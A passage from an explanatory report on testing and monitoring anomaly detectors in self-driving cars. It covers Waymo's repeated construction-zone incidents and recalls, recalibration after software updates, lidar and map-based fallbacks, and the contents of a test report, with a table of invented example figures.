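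Monitoring must also continue after a repair. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because they had again entered construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo must show the state that its new corrections work before the cars can return. A federal inquiry concerns a similar pattern with stopped school buses. Most of those violations came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo also issued two more safety recalls that month, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

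Deng's experiments don't support a universal recalibration schedule. He recommends considering recalibration after a change to the detector, camera, lighting, tools, material or production process, or when normal scores shift. Software updates can make it a frequent task. Avride released three updates between January 5 and March 26, 2026, for the sideways manoeuvres alone. After any update that changes the anomaly scores, a team can reset the threshold by replaying stored normal drives through the new software, but it must also replay the test objects, because their scores may have changed too.

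### Fallbacks that do not use the anomaly score

Rejecting a doubtful prediction doesn't remove the hazard, so the vehicle's fallback has to suit the hazard and shouldn't fail for the same reasons as the detector. Henriksson and colleagues suggest that the vehicle should proceed with caution after a rejection, but the Waymo car that encountered the flood slowed down and still entered the water.

Lidar and radar can serve as a fallback for the camera detector because they measure distance. A raised object reflects the signal whether or not it resembles anything in the training images, so a simple rule can stop the car if something solid is in its path. The benefit depends on how often both systems miss the same object. Suppose the camera detector and the lidar rule each miss 20% of unknown objects. If their misses are independent, 4% of unknown objects go undetected. If the lidar rule misses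 half of the objects that the camera detector misses, 10% go undetected, and if both miss exactly the same objects, 20% do.

Thin or low objects may be difficult for both the camera and a second sensor. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and they have still hit chains and gates. A team should therefore test the combined system on the objects that the camera detector missed. A second sensor also produces false alarms of its own.

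In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. FSD's remaining fallback was the driver, who has no time to act on a warning given immediately before impact. NHTSA does not claim that radar would have prevented the nine crashes.

Other fallbacks don't involve detecting the object. After the utility-pole crash, Waymo added hard road edges near poles to its map. After the flood, it stopped its cars from using certain faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. These measures work only for hazards that someone has anticipated, so they wouldn't help with an unexpected object such as a sleigh. Zoox has a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, which can limit further harm but can't prevent the first collision.

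### What a test report should contain

A test report should give the false-alarm rate and recall at the chosen threshold, and show that the objects caused the alarms. Deng checked this by comparing the highest-scoring locations in each image with the outline of that image's defect and with the outlines of defects from other images.

Under LSM-2 lighting, DINOv2 raised an alarm and overlapped the correct outline in 68.7% of cases, but it overlapped outlines from other images almost as often, in 68.0%. So the overlap is poor evidence that the detector had located the defects, although it may have located them if they all lay in similar places. Under ASM lighting, the figures were 38.2% and 12.3%, which is much better evidence. Road tests could have the same problem as the LSM-2 test if testers always put obstacles in the middle of the lane.

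The report should also include failed runs. In one of Deng's seven runs with the EfficientAD detector, a division by zero left the scores undefined. He reports the run as failed and keeps it in the total. In most programming languages, the test "score > threshold" is false for an undefined score, so a car with this fault would raise no alarms, as if there were no unknown objects on the road.

The table gives the minimum contents, with invented entries for a road detector:

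| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and threshold | Version 4.2, threshold 3.15, both fixed before testing |
| Data used to set the threshold | 400 normal drives in the target city; no labelled outliers |
| Assumed costs and frequency | A miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm; 1 unknown object per 100,000 km |
| Effect of those assumptions | Best threshold between 2.58 and 3.73 for frequencies ten times higher or lower |
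| False alarms | 81 in 100,000 km of new driving; 95% upper limit of 97 |
| Recall at the same threshold | 48 of 60 objects; 95% lower limit of 69% |
| Source of the test objects | Props chosen by the team, each used once at a different site |
| Misses by type | 9 of the 12 missed objects were less than 20 cm high |
| Response | The car stopped in time for 45 of the 48 detected objects |
| Failed runs | 2 of 62 attempts produced no valid score; neither counts towards the 60 |
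| Conditions not tested | Snow, night driving and speeds above 80 km/h |
| Monitoring and fallback | Review after more than 28 alarms in a day; separate lidar rule for braking |

The lower limit of 69% applies only to the kinds of object the team chose and the conditions it tested.
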